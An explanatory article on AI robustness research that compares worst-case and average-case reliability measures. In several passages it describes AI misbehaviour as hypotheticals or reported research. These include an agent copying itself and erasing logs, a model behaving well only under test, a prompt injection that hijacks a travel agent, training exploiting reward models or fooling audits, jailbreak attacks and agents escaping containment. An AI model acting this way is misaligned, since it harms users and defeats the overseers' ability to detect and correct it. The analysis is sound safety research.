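# Worst-case and average-case reliability as targets for AI robustness research

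## The argument for targeting worst-case reliability

Robustness in machine learning is a system's ability to keep working when its inputs are unusual, damaged or hostile. Researchers first studied it mostly in programs that label photos, and later in chatbots and software agents. They disagree about whether to target average-case or worst-case reliability. Average-case reliability is how often a system behaves acceptably on inputs drawn from a stated distribution, such as the photos that phone users ordinarily take. Worst-case reliability is how the system behaves on the most damaging input in a stated set. A classifier that labels 99% of ordinary photos correctly can still fail on almost every photo that an attacker can adjust.

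According to one argument in AI safety, researchers who worry about catastrophe should focus on the worst case, because companies will improve average performance anyway and disaster would come from rare failures and from inputs chosen to cause failure.

### Models, data and benchmarks

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, an algorithm runs the model on many examples, measures its error (the "loss") and changes the parameters to reduce that error. The examples come from a source called the training distribution, which for a photo classifier might be labelled pictures from the web. Training directly corrects the model only on inputs from this distribution, so its behaviour on other inputs depends on how well it generalises.

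A benchmark is a fixed task with a score, which lets researchers compare models. For years, ImageNet was the standard benchmark in image recognition. A model sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, and researchers count its errors on pictures it wasn't trained on. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024), a study of safety benchmarks, points out that a benchmark is an implicit competition among developers as well as a diagnostic tool. What a field measures therefore influences where its money and effort go, so the choice between average-case and worst-case scores partly determines what people will work on.

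In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, a guide to analysing existential risk from AI, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) list robustness alongside three other kinds of safety research. Monitoring identifies hazards, alignment makes the models themselves less hazardous, and systemic safety deals with the surrounding institutions and uses. Robustness research makes the system less vulnerable to a hazard without removing the hazard. The hazards they have in mind include adversaries, unusual situations and unforeseen extreme events.

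### Two early kinds of robustness test

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built an average-case test called ImageNet-C. They applied 15 types of algorithmically generated corruption to ImageNet photographs, including noise, motion blur, snow, fog and compression artefacts, each at five strengths. They asked researchers not to train on these corruptions, because the aim was to measure how networks cope with damage that is new to them. A network's score for each type is its total error over the five strengths divided by that of AlexNet, a 2012 network used as the baseline. The overall score is the mean over all 15 types, expressed as a percentage, so AlexNet scores 100.

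ResNet-50, a later network, scored 76.7, meaning it made roughly three-quarters as many errors as AlexNet on damaged images. But it was also more accurate on clean photographs, with an error rate of 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%. Hendrycks and Dietterich measured how far each network's error rose between clean and damaged images, and found negligible change from the AlexNet generation to the ResNet generation. The newer networks handled damage such as fog better mainly because they were more accurate on images in general.

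Other tests in this family use unaltered pictures. ImageNet-A, for example, consists of natural photographs that image models tend to misclassify.

An attacker's test also starts from ordinary photographs, but the changes made to them depend on the network being tested. The tester limits how much the image may change, then searches within that limit for the change that raises the network's loss the most. Projected gradient descent, a common search method, calculates how a slight change to each pixel would alter the loss, moves the image a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls the image back if it has exceeded the limit, and repeats. Ren and colleagues, using this method on ImageNet, set the limit at 8/255, about 3% of the range of a pixel's values.

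*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) turned this search into a training method called adversarial training, which finds damaging versions of the training images and then trains on them as usual. The loss on attacked images fell consistently during training. A classical theorem in optimisation explains why this should work. If the loss function is smooth and the search has found the worst image, a training step on that image is also a step towards lower worst-case loss. The second condition is the problem, because a search can stop short of the worst image without anyone knowing.

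Hendrycks and Dietterich tested every network on the same images and averaged the errors. An attacker makes images for one particular network to find its weakest point. A disastrous failure can have little effect on an average if it is rare enough, but an attacker searches for damaging inputs regardless of how often they would occur naturally.

A network can have a high average-case score and a low worst-case score. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) reviews earlier mathematical proofs that a network can withstand random noise and remain open to attack. Hendrycks and Dietterich found a practical example in Adversarial Logit Pairing, a training method meant to defend against attackers. Attackers had found a way around it, but it still made networks considerably steadier under everyday disturbances such as small shifts and changes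 of brightness. Anyone who judged the method by its average-case benefit would have thought it a success.

### Differential progress

Extra effort on worst-case reliability is justified only if the work is useful and adds something that would not have arrived anyway. The idea behind this test comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) argued that nobody can reliably stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, at least in a world of many independent powers, but that people can influence how fast technologies arrive and in what order. He therefore recommended "differential technological development", which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In his example of nanotechnology, defence systems should be in place before many independent powers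 can build the weapons. He considered advances that help attack and defence equally to be neutral for security in most cases.

Others later turned the idea into advice for funders. Nielsen (2024), who credits Bostrom with the term but not the concept, describes special interest in applying it to synthetic biology and artificial superintelligence. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) suggested that it could inform government research priorities, regulation, philanthropy and corporate policy. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), by the same group, took low-emission technology as the precedent, because deliberately managing timing there has helped to limit a harm.

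Hendrycks and Mazeika applied the idea within AI research, where the separation is harder to make. Bostrom compared whole technologies, whereas AI researchers compare methods for building one technology, and a single method often makes a model both safer and more capable. Suppose models B and C both score better on safety than model A, but B has the same general ability as A while C is more capable overall. Hendrycks and Mazeika call C's extra ability a "capabilities externality". They consider its effect on safety mixed, since a more intelligent model avoids some accidents but can also do more harm if misused. They ask researchers to report a method's effects on both safety and capabilities, and to improve the balance between them so that they make differential safety progress, which is the gain in safety beyond what would have happened by default.

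Some researchers object that certain long-term safety problems cannot be studied until models become more capable. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many neglected problems can already be studied, and that safety researchers can let the rest of the field raise capabilities and then use the results. The argument for worst-case work extends this reply by including average-case robustness among the things the rest of the field will supply.

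### The premises

The argument then runs as follows.

1. Catastrophic risk from AI lies in rare failures and in inputs chosen to cause failure.
2. Average-case robustness is commercially rewarded, so companies would pursue it regardless of what safety researchers do.
3. Worst-case reliability does not follow from average-case robustness.
4. Work on worst-case reliability can succeed.

Therefore, extra safety effort should go to worst-case reliability.

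This is a reconstruction. The writers behind it each defend a part, and some of them would reject the whole.

Premise 1, about where catastrophe comes from, goes back to Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who argued in 2018 that good average performance on the training distribution is not enough for systems able to do fast and irreversible damage. The premise covers both tail failures, which occur rarely on ordinary inputs without an attacker seeking them, and adversarial inputs, which a person or other optimising process picks because they make the system fail. The process need not involve malice. Hendrycks and Mazeika describe an AI system that learns to earn high scores from a second model standing in for human values. If the scoring model has weaknesses, the system can end up exploiting them as it pursues high scores.

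Hendrycks and Mazeika also regard a problem as more likely to be neglected if solving it mainly helps against rare but highly consequential events, and they stress that nobody can tolerate a permanent catastrophe even once. However, they prefer an average-case measure, "nines of reliability", defined as k = −log₁₀(1 − p) for a success probability p, so that 99.99% is four nines. Each further nine cuts the probability of failure by a factor of ten and, on the simplifying assumption that existential catastrophes arrive at random at a constant rate, makes the expected lifetime of civilisation ten times longer. A reader can accept all of this and conclude that safety researchers should aim for extremely high average-case reliability.

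Premise 2, about commercial reward, has the least support of the four in this literature. Bostrom's remark about commercial potential gives it some support, since profitable things tend to get built. Ren and colleagues come closer when they advise safety researchers to put less weight on problems that larger models are likely to solve by themselves, but that advice is based on what improves with scale, not on what customers pay for. They also report an argument against the premise, that a lack of robustness had kept self-driving cars from wide use. If that is right, companies can also make money by handling unusual situations, including some very rare ones.

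Premise 3, that average-case robustness does not bring worst-case reliability with it, resembles what Ren and colleagues call the "corner case" argument. They point out that a person who becomes more resistant to poison does not become much more intelligent, and that a program hardened against fuzzing (bombardment with malformed inputs) does not become faster or easier to use. These analogies suggest that worst-case work adds little to general ability, and so has few capabilities externalities. Premise 3 depends on the converse, that general ability and good average performance do not bring worst-case reliability. Another item on their list supports this better, namely that optical illusions still fool humans despite their intelligence, and that attackers grow stronger as defenders do.

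Ren and colleagues include the corner-case argument in a list of intuitive arguments that they call "dubious". The list also includes opposing arguments, such as the claim that a true superintelligence would never fall for trivial tricks. They object that verbal arguments of this type can sound equally good on both sides, so they measured how closely safety scores are correlated with general ability. For adversarial robustness, they found that the answer depends on the benchmark. They did not find that premise 3 is false.

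How demanding premise 4 is depends on what counts as success. If success means a proof that no allowed input causes harm, early results were discouraging. Hendrycks and Dietterich observed that new attacks often quickly broke new defences, with some exceptions for small images. Hendrycks and Mazeika propose a less demanding goal. They think total reliability is impossible for real systems, partly because adversaries exist, and recommend making attacks harder so that fewer people attempt them and the attempts do less damage. By that standard, a defence that an attacker can eventually break may still be worth having.

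### Three different conclusions

People who accept the premises can draw three different conclusions. The weakest is that worst-case reliability matters. Premise 1 is nearly enough to establish this conclusion, which would hold even if every company already spent heavily on defences.

None of the four premises states that worst-case reliability is neglected, which depends on how much is being spent on it at a given time. Companies might pursue average-case robustness for its commercial value and also pay for protection against attackers, because a public breach loses them customers. The argument therefore needs a further premise that companies, left to themselves, will do too little about the worst case. Without it, premises 2 and 3 show only that average-case work won't produce worst-case reliability, and leave open whether somebody else is already doing the work that would.

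The strongest claim is that worst-case reliability is the best metric for safety progress. A problem can be important and neglected and still be a poor metric. An attack test reports the worst input that the tester found, so a good score may reflect a weak attacker. Ren and colleagues want safety benchmarks that do not simply rise with general ability, which favors attack tests, but they caution that a low correlation with ability is little evidence of a benchmark's quality. A worst-case score also doesn't measure how often failures happen, so it would not change if engineers made a disastrous failure ten times rarer without eliminating it.

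## Measures of reliability between the average and the worst case

Researchers have defined several measures of reliability that lie between the average case and the worst case. All of them start from the model's loss on an input x, written ℓ(x). In the simplest version, the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. E[...] denotes an average over inputs drawn from a stated distribution.

### Averages, groups and maxima

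The expected loss is simply E[ℓ(x)]. When every failure counts as 1, it equals the failure rate p.

Two models with the same expected loss can fail in very different places. Worst-group loss exposes some of these differences. The tester divides the inputs into groups, such as languages or age bands, and reports the average loss in the group where the model does worst:

max over groups g of E[ℓ(x) | x in g]

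Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of requests in common languages, which make up 99% of traffic, and on 10% of requests in rare ones. Its expected loss is about 0.2%, and its worst-group loss is 10%. If rare languages grow to 30% of traffic, the overall failure rate rises to about 3%. It cannot exceed 10% under any mix of the two groups, as long as the failure rate within each group stays the same. But somebody has to choose the groups in advance, and worst-group loss still averages over the requests within each group.

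Conditional value at risk, a measure from portfolio finance, needs no groups. It is the mean loss over the worst share α of outcomes:

CVaR = E[ℓ | ℓ ≥ v], where v is the level of loss that only the worst α of outcomes reach

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst α fraction of cases. At α = 100% it is the expected loss, and as α shrinks it approaches the largest loss that has any real chance of occurring. If every failure counts as 1 and every success as 0, CVaR adds little to the failure rate p, because it equals p/α whenever p is below α. It becomes useful when some failures are worse than others.

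In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) score the safety of AI agents, which are models that act through software tools, by multiplying the probability that an agent breaks a rule by the average severity when it does. A minor breach counts 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a severe one 1. An agent that commits minor breaches on 4% of tasks therefore carries the same risk, 0.01, as an agent that commits severe breaches on 1%. The mean over the worst 1% of tasks is 0.25 for the first agent and 1 for the second. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging it with other qualities would hide rare disasters, but their safety score is itself an average and can hide them too.

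Two further measures concern small changes to an input. Let Δ be the set of allowed changes and δ one change from that set. If δ is random, the tester can report the probability that the model fails on x + δ, averaged over inputs. If an attacker picks δ, the measure is the adversarial loss:

E[ max over δ in Δ of ℓ(x + δ) ]

Adversarial loss takes the worst case over changes to each input, then averages over inputs. An image classifier with 47% accuracy under attack correctly classified 47% of ordinary photographs despite every change the tester tried. This measure suits cases where the attacker must start from a given photograph, but it suits chatbots less well because the attacker writes the whole message.

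The strict maximum, max over all x of ℓ(x), is the loss on the worst input in the set and involves no averaging.

### Formulas that interpolate

Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, connect random changes to adversarial ones through a single parameter, q:

E[ ( E over δ [ ℓ(x + δ)^q ] )^(1/q) ]

Raising each loss to the power q gives large losses more weight, and the outer root returns the result to the original scale. At q = 1, the formula is the average loss under random changes. As q goes to infinity, it approaches the adversarial loss. Suppose the loss on one image is 10 for 1% of the allowed changes and 0 for all others. The measure is then 0.1 at q = 1, 1 at q = 2, about 6.3 at q = 10 and about 9.5 at q = 100.

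Rice and colleagues tried the measure on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They compared three networks, allowing each pixel to change by up to 3% of its range.

| Training method | Random changes (q = 1) | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.453 | 0.841 | 2.718 | 4.991 | 18.142 |
| On randomly changed images | 0.405 | 0.546 | 1.490 | 3.140 | 14.240 |
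| Adversarial | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.796 | 1.411 |

The network trained on randomly changed images has the lowest loss at q = 1 and q = 10. At q = 100 the adversarially trained network has the lowest loss, and under attack its loss is at most a tenth of the others'. The networks are the same in every column, so the ranking depends on how heavily the measure weights rare, damaging changes to the images.

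The measure is hard to estimate when q is large. For the ordinary network at q = 1,000, plain random sampling gave an estimate of 1.216, while a method that steers sampling towards high-loss changes gave 4.991. A direct attack found an average loss of 18.142. Random sampling rarely finds the changes that matter most, which also makes very low failure rates hard to estimate.

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, object that q has no clear practical meaning, since nobody can tell how much protection q = 100 gives. They instead use a tolerance ρ, the share of changes on which the model may do badly. For each input, they take the smallest number u such that the loss exceeds u on at most a share ρ of the random changes. If the loss only records whether the model mislabels an image, the image counts as robust when at most a share ρ of the changes cause a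 mislabel. Because u is difficult to optimise directly, they train the model by minimising the conditional value at risk, which is always at least as large as u.

The ranking of the networks again changed with the measure. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, ordinary training gave 94.4% accuracy, adversarial training 84.4% and the proposed method 93.8%. When an image counted as correct only if the model classified at least 99% of its random variations correctly, ordinary training scored 79.2%, adversarial training 82.3% and the proposed method 88.6%. Against an attacker with the 8/255 limit, ordinary training scored 1.3%, adversarial training 47.1% and the proposed method 0.7%.

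A proof for a simple problem with two overlapping clouds of data explains why tolerating a few failures sacrifices much less accuracy than tolerating none. The accuracy a linear classifier loses by being robust to all but a share ρ of input changes shrinks towards zero as the number of input dimensions grows, but at ρ = 0 the loss does not shrink. The difference arises because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, a random change hardly ever points in the one direction that hurts the classifier.

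An attacker, however, will look for that direction. Robey and colleagues argue that worst-case training overcompensates for rare events, and their argument is reasonable when weather or a noisy camera produces the changes. But their 0.7% figure shows that the tolerance gives little protection against someone who searches for the exceptions.

### Two models and several rankings

Two imaginary models illustrate the effect. Model A fails on 1 in 10,000 ordinary requests, and its failures are so irregular that even an expert can find them only by sampling. Model B fails on 1 in 1,000,000 ordinary requests, but one phrase always triggers a failure, and people can learn the phrase.

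| Measure | Model A | Model B | More reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected failures in a million ordinary requests | 100 | 1 | B |
| Mean loss over the worst 1% of requests | 0.01 | 0.0001 | B |
| q-measure over ordinary requests, q = 10 | 0.40 | 0.25 | B |
| Strict maximum | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| Chance of failure, attacker with 100 tries who knows the phrase | about 1% | nearly 100% | A |
| Chance of failure, attacker with 100 tries who does not know it | about 1% | about 0.01% | B |

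The interpolating formulas never rank A above B, because they depend only on how often losses of each size occur on ordinary requests, and A fails more often. Increasing q or shrinking α narrows B's lead until the models tie. A ranks above B only when the measure accounts for a person who knows something about B.

"Worst case" therefore means little without a threat model, which states what an attacker can change, what they know and what resources they have. B is safer if a filter removes the phrase from incoming messages, or if the attacker has not learned it. If the attacker has 30,000 tries instead of 100, A has a 95% chance of failing at least once, and its advantage over B nearly disappears. Attackers' knowledge also changes over time. Once somebody publishes B's phrase, any attacker can use it, but finding a failure in A doesn't help anyone else.

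If all failures count equally, the strict maximum cannot rank A against B, or any two systems that both fail somewhere. It can only separate a flawless system from a flawed one. If failures differ in severity, it can also rank flawed systems by their worst failure, for example when one agent's worst possible action is sending a rude email and another's is deleting a customer database. Even then, the result can depend on one test item. *Towards an Intrinsic Definition of Robustness for a Classifier* (2020) considers the smallest change that makes a classifier err on each example, and notes that dropping the most fragile example from a dataset would probably change the worst-case score.

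Budgets also matter in tests of real language models. Testers usually report the share of harmful requests that an attack gets through within a fixed number of tries. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) describe two hypothetical models. One writes a defamatory article at the first request, while the other refuses nine times and complies on the tenth. With a budget of ten tries, both score 100%. The paper proposes a measure similar to the "work factor" in computer security, which is the effort needed to break a system. Ehghaghi and colleagues plot the share of successful attacks against the computation the attacker has used, then report how much computation it takes to reach a 50% success rate.

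The attacker's method matters as much as the budget. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared a small open model, Qwen3-4B, with a version that had received extra safety training. When the attacker used a second language model to reword requests, the success rate after ten steps was 98% against the original model and 75% against the safety-trained version. When the attacker could read the model's parameters and compute which characters to add, the success rate was 36% against the original and 67% against the safety-trained version.

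Computation is an imperfect measure of an attacker's effort. Ehghaghi and colleagues count the computation used to run the target model, so a large model can look harder to break partly because it takes more to run. Someone attacking a hosted chatbot does not supply that computation and pays either per request or nothing.

### Nines and exposure

A failure rate per use does not tell an operator what to expect over the life of a system, which also depends on how often people use it. If each use fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in N uses is

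1 − (1 − p)^N, or approximately 1 − e^(−Np)

A system with six nines of reliability fails on average once in a million uses, so the chance of at least one failure over a million uses is about 63%. Seven nines reduce that chance to about 10%, and eight to about 1%. Each tenfold increase in use cancels the gain from one added nine. Over a billion uses, a system with eight nines would be expected to fail ten times, and keeping the chance of any failure to 1% would require eleven nines.

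Whether the expected number of failures or the chance of at least one failure matters more depends on what happens after a failure. A shop that refunds wrong orders can budget for the expected number. In a high-stakes setting, where a single failure can be catastrophic and nobody can correct it afterwards, the chance of at least one failure matters more. Hendrycks and Mazeika express this in a schematic equation, risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability / ability to cope, and warn that the ability to cope may be zero if people lose control of a powerful AI system.

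A reliability figure in nines also needs a unit. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, or nine nines per hour. For an AI agent, the unit could be a tool call, a task or a day of operation. An agent with three nines per step (99.9%) completes a 100-step task about 90% of the time, or one nine per task, if the steps fail independently and any error ruins the task.

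Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, require any reliability claim to state what counts as a failure, the operating conditions and the evidence. To show why exposure matters, they use 479 cases in which self-driving cars from four manufacturers left autonomous mode on Californian roads between December 2017 and November 2019. The manufacturers rank differently by number of cases than by cases per mile driven.

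### Failures that come together

The exposure formula assumes independent failures, which is often wrong for AI systems because many users share one model. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that allows for uncertainty about the failure rate. If θ is the unknown rate, the chance of N uses without a failure is E[(1 − θ)^N], averaged over the possible values of θ.

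Suppose there is a 90% chance that a model has no flaw at all, and a 10% chance that it has one that makes it fail once in 100,000 uses. The average failure rate is still one in a million, as before, but the chance of at least one failure in a million uses drops from 63% to about 10%. If failures do occur, there are about ten of them. Shared flaws are therefore better than independent failures if any single failure would be ruinous, but worse if society can absorb isolated failures and not many at the same time.

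Correlation is more plainly harmful when one component is supposed to catch another's mistakes. If a worker and a checker each fail once in 1,000 tasks, independently, both fail together once in a million. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested the independence assumption in 18,000 runs in which one AI agent handed work to another. When both agents were copies of the same model, both failed in 90% of the runs in which at least one failed. If that overlap held at a failure rate of one in 1,000, worker and checker would fail together about once in 1,060 tasks, so the checker would add almost no protection. Using a different model for the second agent reduced the overlap significantly, but choosing models from different companies brought no further significant reduction.

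Different models also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models did so more often. If that pattern continues, more accurate models will be less useful as backups for one another than their individual scores suggest. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

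Tunctürk and colleagues give a reliability formula for three models that vote, in which a fraction γ of the strongest model's failures are common to all three. At γ = 1 the vote can never be more reliable than the strongest model. The program that counts the votes can also fail, and adding models cannot push the system's failure rate below that program's own. In their trial, which extracted hazard warnings for nine chemicals, voting protected against the weakest model but did not clearly beat the best one, though they note that nine chemicals are too few to settle the comparison.

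An adversarial input is an extreme case of a shared cause of failure. The phrase that makes Model B fail works on every copy of it, so an operator running a thousand copies could have a thousand failures at once.

### Four kinds of failure

Researchers use "robustness failure" for at least four different things, and a measure that suits one can be useless for another.

Model A's failures are tail failures. They occur at a definite rate on the distribution of ordinary requests, so nines, exposure and, where severity varies, conditional value at risk all apply. More testing on ordinary requests will eventually find them, although very low failure rates require an impractical number of tests.

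A second kind of failure appears when the inputs change after testing, for example because the product has reached a new country or a hospital has bought a new scanner. These failures may be common in the new conditions. If the change only alters the mix of groups that the tester already measured, the worst-group loss is still an upper bound on the average loss. Tunctürk and colleagues handle uncertainty about the mix by giving each group a range of possible shares instead of a single figure. Reweighting cannot account for a group that was absent from the test, so Pan and colleagues treat reliability evidence as valid only while the operating conditions stay materially the same.

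For adversarial inputs, the appropriate measure is the attacker's chance of success under a stated threat model and budget. Rabanser and colleagues count only natural variation and accidental faults in their reliability measures, so a high score is not evidence that a system resists attack.

Finally, a system can cause a failure itself under particular conditions. A model might have learned to behave acceptably in situations that resemble a test and to pursue some other aim elsewhere. This would be a malign failure, in which the system competently pursues a harmful end, as opposed to a benign failure, which results from incompetence. Such a failure can occur without an attacker or an unusual input. Hendrycks and Mazeika include hidden functions and deception among the hazards of advanced AI, but they assign the detection of hidden functions to monitoring research, so they would not call every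 such case a robustness problem. Pan and colleagues likewise separate wrong predictions from failures of "agentic conduct", such as acting without authorisation, and cite cybersecurity evaluations in which agents got past their containment and affected real systems.

The same fault can be a different kind of failure depending on its cause. Model B's phrase leads to a tail failure if a user types it by accident, but it is an adversarial input if someone types it deliberately. If B learned during training to misbehave on a cue that appears in ordinary work but not in tests, the failure is the kind that the system itself causes.

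If a system fails only under a certain condition, its failure rate in use is the probability that the condition holds multiplied by the probability of failure when it does. If the condition never holds during testing, testers will record no failures, however many trials they run and whatever the failure rate in use.

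## Why average performance does not bound catastrophic risk, and when it is enough

Premise 1 of the argument is that catastrophic risk comes from rare failures and from inputs chosen to cause failure. Good average performance can still limit risk if deployment inputs resemble the test inputs and the harm from any one failure is bounded.

If a tester measures a failure rate p and no failure can cause more than H in harm, the expected harm per use is at most pH. A refund program that errs on one order in 1,000 and can never pay out more than $50 loses at most 5 cents per order on average. The formula doesn't help when nobody can put an upper limit on the harm from a failure, for example because it could kill many people.

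Test inputs need not match those in use exactly. If the failure rate in the test is p, and no kind of input is more than κ times as common in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most κp. When every failure counts as 1, this limit equals the conditional value at risk for α = 1/κ. For example, if the test failure rate is one in a million and κ is 1,000, the failure rate in use is at most one in 1,000. But an attacker can make a damaging prompt that had a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing in the test as common as they like by sending it repeatedly. The limit also fails to hold if people send inputs that the test could never have produced.

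### Malign and benign failures

Christiano's 2018 argument is about systems that meet neither condition. A powerful system could do irreversible damage quickly, so its developers would have no chance to collect examples of a catastrophic failure and retrain it. He therefore wanted assurance that a system will never fail too badly, even when its inputs change or the failure is very improbable. He thought the difficulty of getting this assurance was one of the most likely reasons that alignment might prove impossible for AI built with current machine-learning methods.

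He was most interested in preventing malign failures rather than benign ones, and did not ask for a system that never makes mistakes. Suppose an AI agent that looks after a company's servers encounters an error message unlike any in its training. If it types useless commands, the failure is benign, even if the company's website goes down. If it uses its knowledge of the servers to copy itself elsewhere and erase the logs, the failure is malign.

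Christiano thought this narrower target was easier to reach because an overseer much more capable than the model in training could realistically recognise a malign failure from an input and the model's output. Developers could then aim for a model that never gives an output the overseer would call catastrophically bad. The plan depends on having such an overseer. He hoped to obtain one by "amplification", in which a trusted but weaker system answers hard questions with the help of many copies of itself.

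Another of his reasons concerns how models acquire skill. A malign failure takes competence, and training makes a part of the model competent only if that part does something on the training data. So whatever produces a malign failure must already be active during training, perhaps harmlessly, and researchers might find it by examining the model at work on ordinary examples. Christiano imagined aliens who breed humans to be mathematicians. The humans solve every problem they get, and tests of their behaviour find nothing wrong. The aliens would have to look inside the humans' heads to learn that they work because they expect to die otherwise, and that they would behave very differently if they saw a chance to escape. Because this motive is present during every test, an observer who could read it could detect it before any escape attempt.

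Christiano warned that this reasoning is subtle and easy to get wrong. The boundary between malign and benign failures is also not always clear. He described a system that predicts what a person wants, then searches all possible strategies for the one that best satisfies the prediction. A small error in the prediction looks benign, but it would turn a powerful search against the person's real wishes. He hoped to sharpen the boundary by building systems that stay open to human correction instead of pursuing a best guess about human preferences, but called this hope highly speculative. He proposed several methods for preventing malign failures, including adversarial training, and thought all of them very difficult.

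### Low stakes and high stakes

In 2021 Christiano described when average performance is enough. He called a situation "low-stakes" if no small number of decisions matters much, so that people care only about a system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety laboratory, used "high-stakes" for the opposite case in a 2022 project.

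Whether good average performance is enough depends on how much harm can accumulate before developers can correct the system. If a system makes D decisions a day, retraining takes T days and each bad decision costs c, then a system that gets everything wrong costs D × T × c before its developers replace it. A film recommender might make a million suggestions a day, with each bad one wasting a cent's worth of somebody's time. Failing on every suggestion for a week would cost $70,000, so its operator doesn't need a worst-case guarantee. A program that trades shares may need one, because it can do ruinous damage in less than an hour.

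The discussion below *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, a post on rare problems by alignment researcher John Wentworth, describes an error at Knight Capital, then the largest high-frequency trader in US equities. In August 2012, somebody accidentally connected a component that generated random orders for a simulated market to the real market. The problem was fixed about 45 minutes later, too late to save the firm. Testing missed the error because it arose in deployment, which the firm's tests did not cover.

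Knight's failure was benign in Christiano's sense, since no part of the software was pursuing a harmful goal. Christiano's narrower target, a guarantee against malign failures only, would not have helped, so it leaves out some high-stakes failures. Whether that matters for catastrophe depends on how much damage incompetence alone can do.

### How damaging inputs get chosen

A hostile user can write a damaging input, send it directly, and reword it whenever the model refuses. Most chatbot tests assume this kind of attacker.

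An attacker can also leave the input where an AI agent will find it. An agent that books travel reads web pages and emails written by strangers, and one of them may contain a hidden instruction to forward the user's private messages. The user is honest, and the attacker may never see the agent's reply, but the agent has whatever access to files and accounts the user gave it. A high success rate on ordinary web pages gives little assurance against this attack, because the attacker needs only one page that the agent is likely to visit.

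In other cases no person chooses the input, as when a model in training exploits the weaknesses of a second model that scores its work. The scorer is often a reward model, trained on people's ratings to predict how much they would like an answer. Suppose the reward model is wrong about only one answer in 100,000, and gives each of those bad answers top marks. It looks nearly perfect on answers picked at random. But if a program generates 100,000 different answers and keeps the one with the highest score, there is a 63% chance that they include at least one bad answer, which will score at or near the top.

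*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (FAR AI, 2023) calls the model in training the "main system" and the models that train or check it "helpers". Many plans for aligning AI rely on helpers and fail if the main system exploits them. The risk depends on the main system's ability and incentive to find a helper's weaknesses. FAR AI, a research non-profit, rated five kinds of plan and stressed that the ratings are subjective.

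| Plan | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitation with amplification | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

In scalable oversight, AI systems help people judge work that is too complex for them to judge alone, for instance by debating each other. Both scalable oversight and reward models give the main system its training signal, so it can score well by exploiting weaknesses in the assisting systems or the reward model. People can correct a reward model with online feedback, but the main system may find new weaknesses faster than people can fix them, or may learn to trick the people giving feedback.

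Imitation learning trains a model only to match human demonstrations, so the typical failure is overfitting, which is fairly harmless. However, the method is limited to around human performance. Amplification goes further by letting the imitation-trained model ask questions of copies of itself. The model has an incentive to avoid questions that would make its copies fail, but it also has information about its own weak points, and one corrupted answer could corrupt everything that depends on it.

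Auditing tools inspect a finished model and give no training signal. But if developers abort or adjust training runs until the audit comes out clean, they still select to some extent for models that pass it. A main system that understood its situation and had long-term aims might also try to fool the audit, although it could not practise against it.

In all these cases the danger comes from a search for weaknesses, and the search does not have to be intelligent. FAR AI notes that the adversary may be the ordinary training algorithm. It doubts that more capable helpers would be safe, partly because of its own experiments with superhuman Go programs.

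*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* draws a related distinction, which researchers often miss, between the share of an AI's possible actions that would be devastating and the chance that the AI takes one. Even if that share is tiny, a misaligned AI that is choosing its actions to get past human reviewers will look for exactly those actions. Blocking most of them achieves little, because the AI can use the rest.

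The training algorithm, however, is not designed to produce a harmful model. Some models might pass every check in training and still be dangerous, but the risk of getting one depends on how common they are among the models that training could produce. If half of those models were safe, developers would have even odds of getting a safe one. An average is the right measure of that risk, and a worst-case measure would exaggerate it. So the same project can call for average-case reasoning about how a model becomes misaligned and worst-case reasoning about what a misaligned model would do.

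### Fixing failures as they appear

Engineers often improve a product by fixing problems as testers and customers report them. Wentworth argued that this fails when the danger is concentrated in the rarest events. He imagined a fire insurer with revenue of $2.5 million a month. Claims come to around $5 million about once a year, around $25 million about once a decade, and in general around $N million every N^1.5 months. After each big fire, the company finds a way to prevent fires of that kind. Within a few decades it has eliminated 95% of the fires, but Wentworth held that its expected profit in a random month was still minus infinity. The largest fires have different causes from the ones it has prevented, and preventing the medium-sized fires has removed the warnings it would have had of the largest ones.

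The average loss can be infinite even when every loss is finite. If the probability density of a loss of size x is proportional to 1/x^k, where k is greater than 1 and at most 2, the probabilities add up to 1 but the losses weighted by their probabilities add up to infinity.

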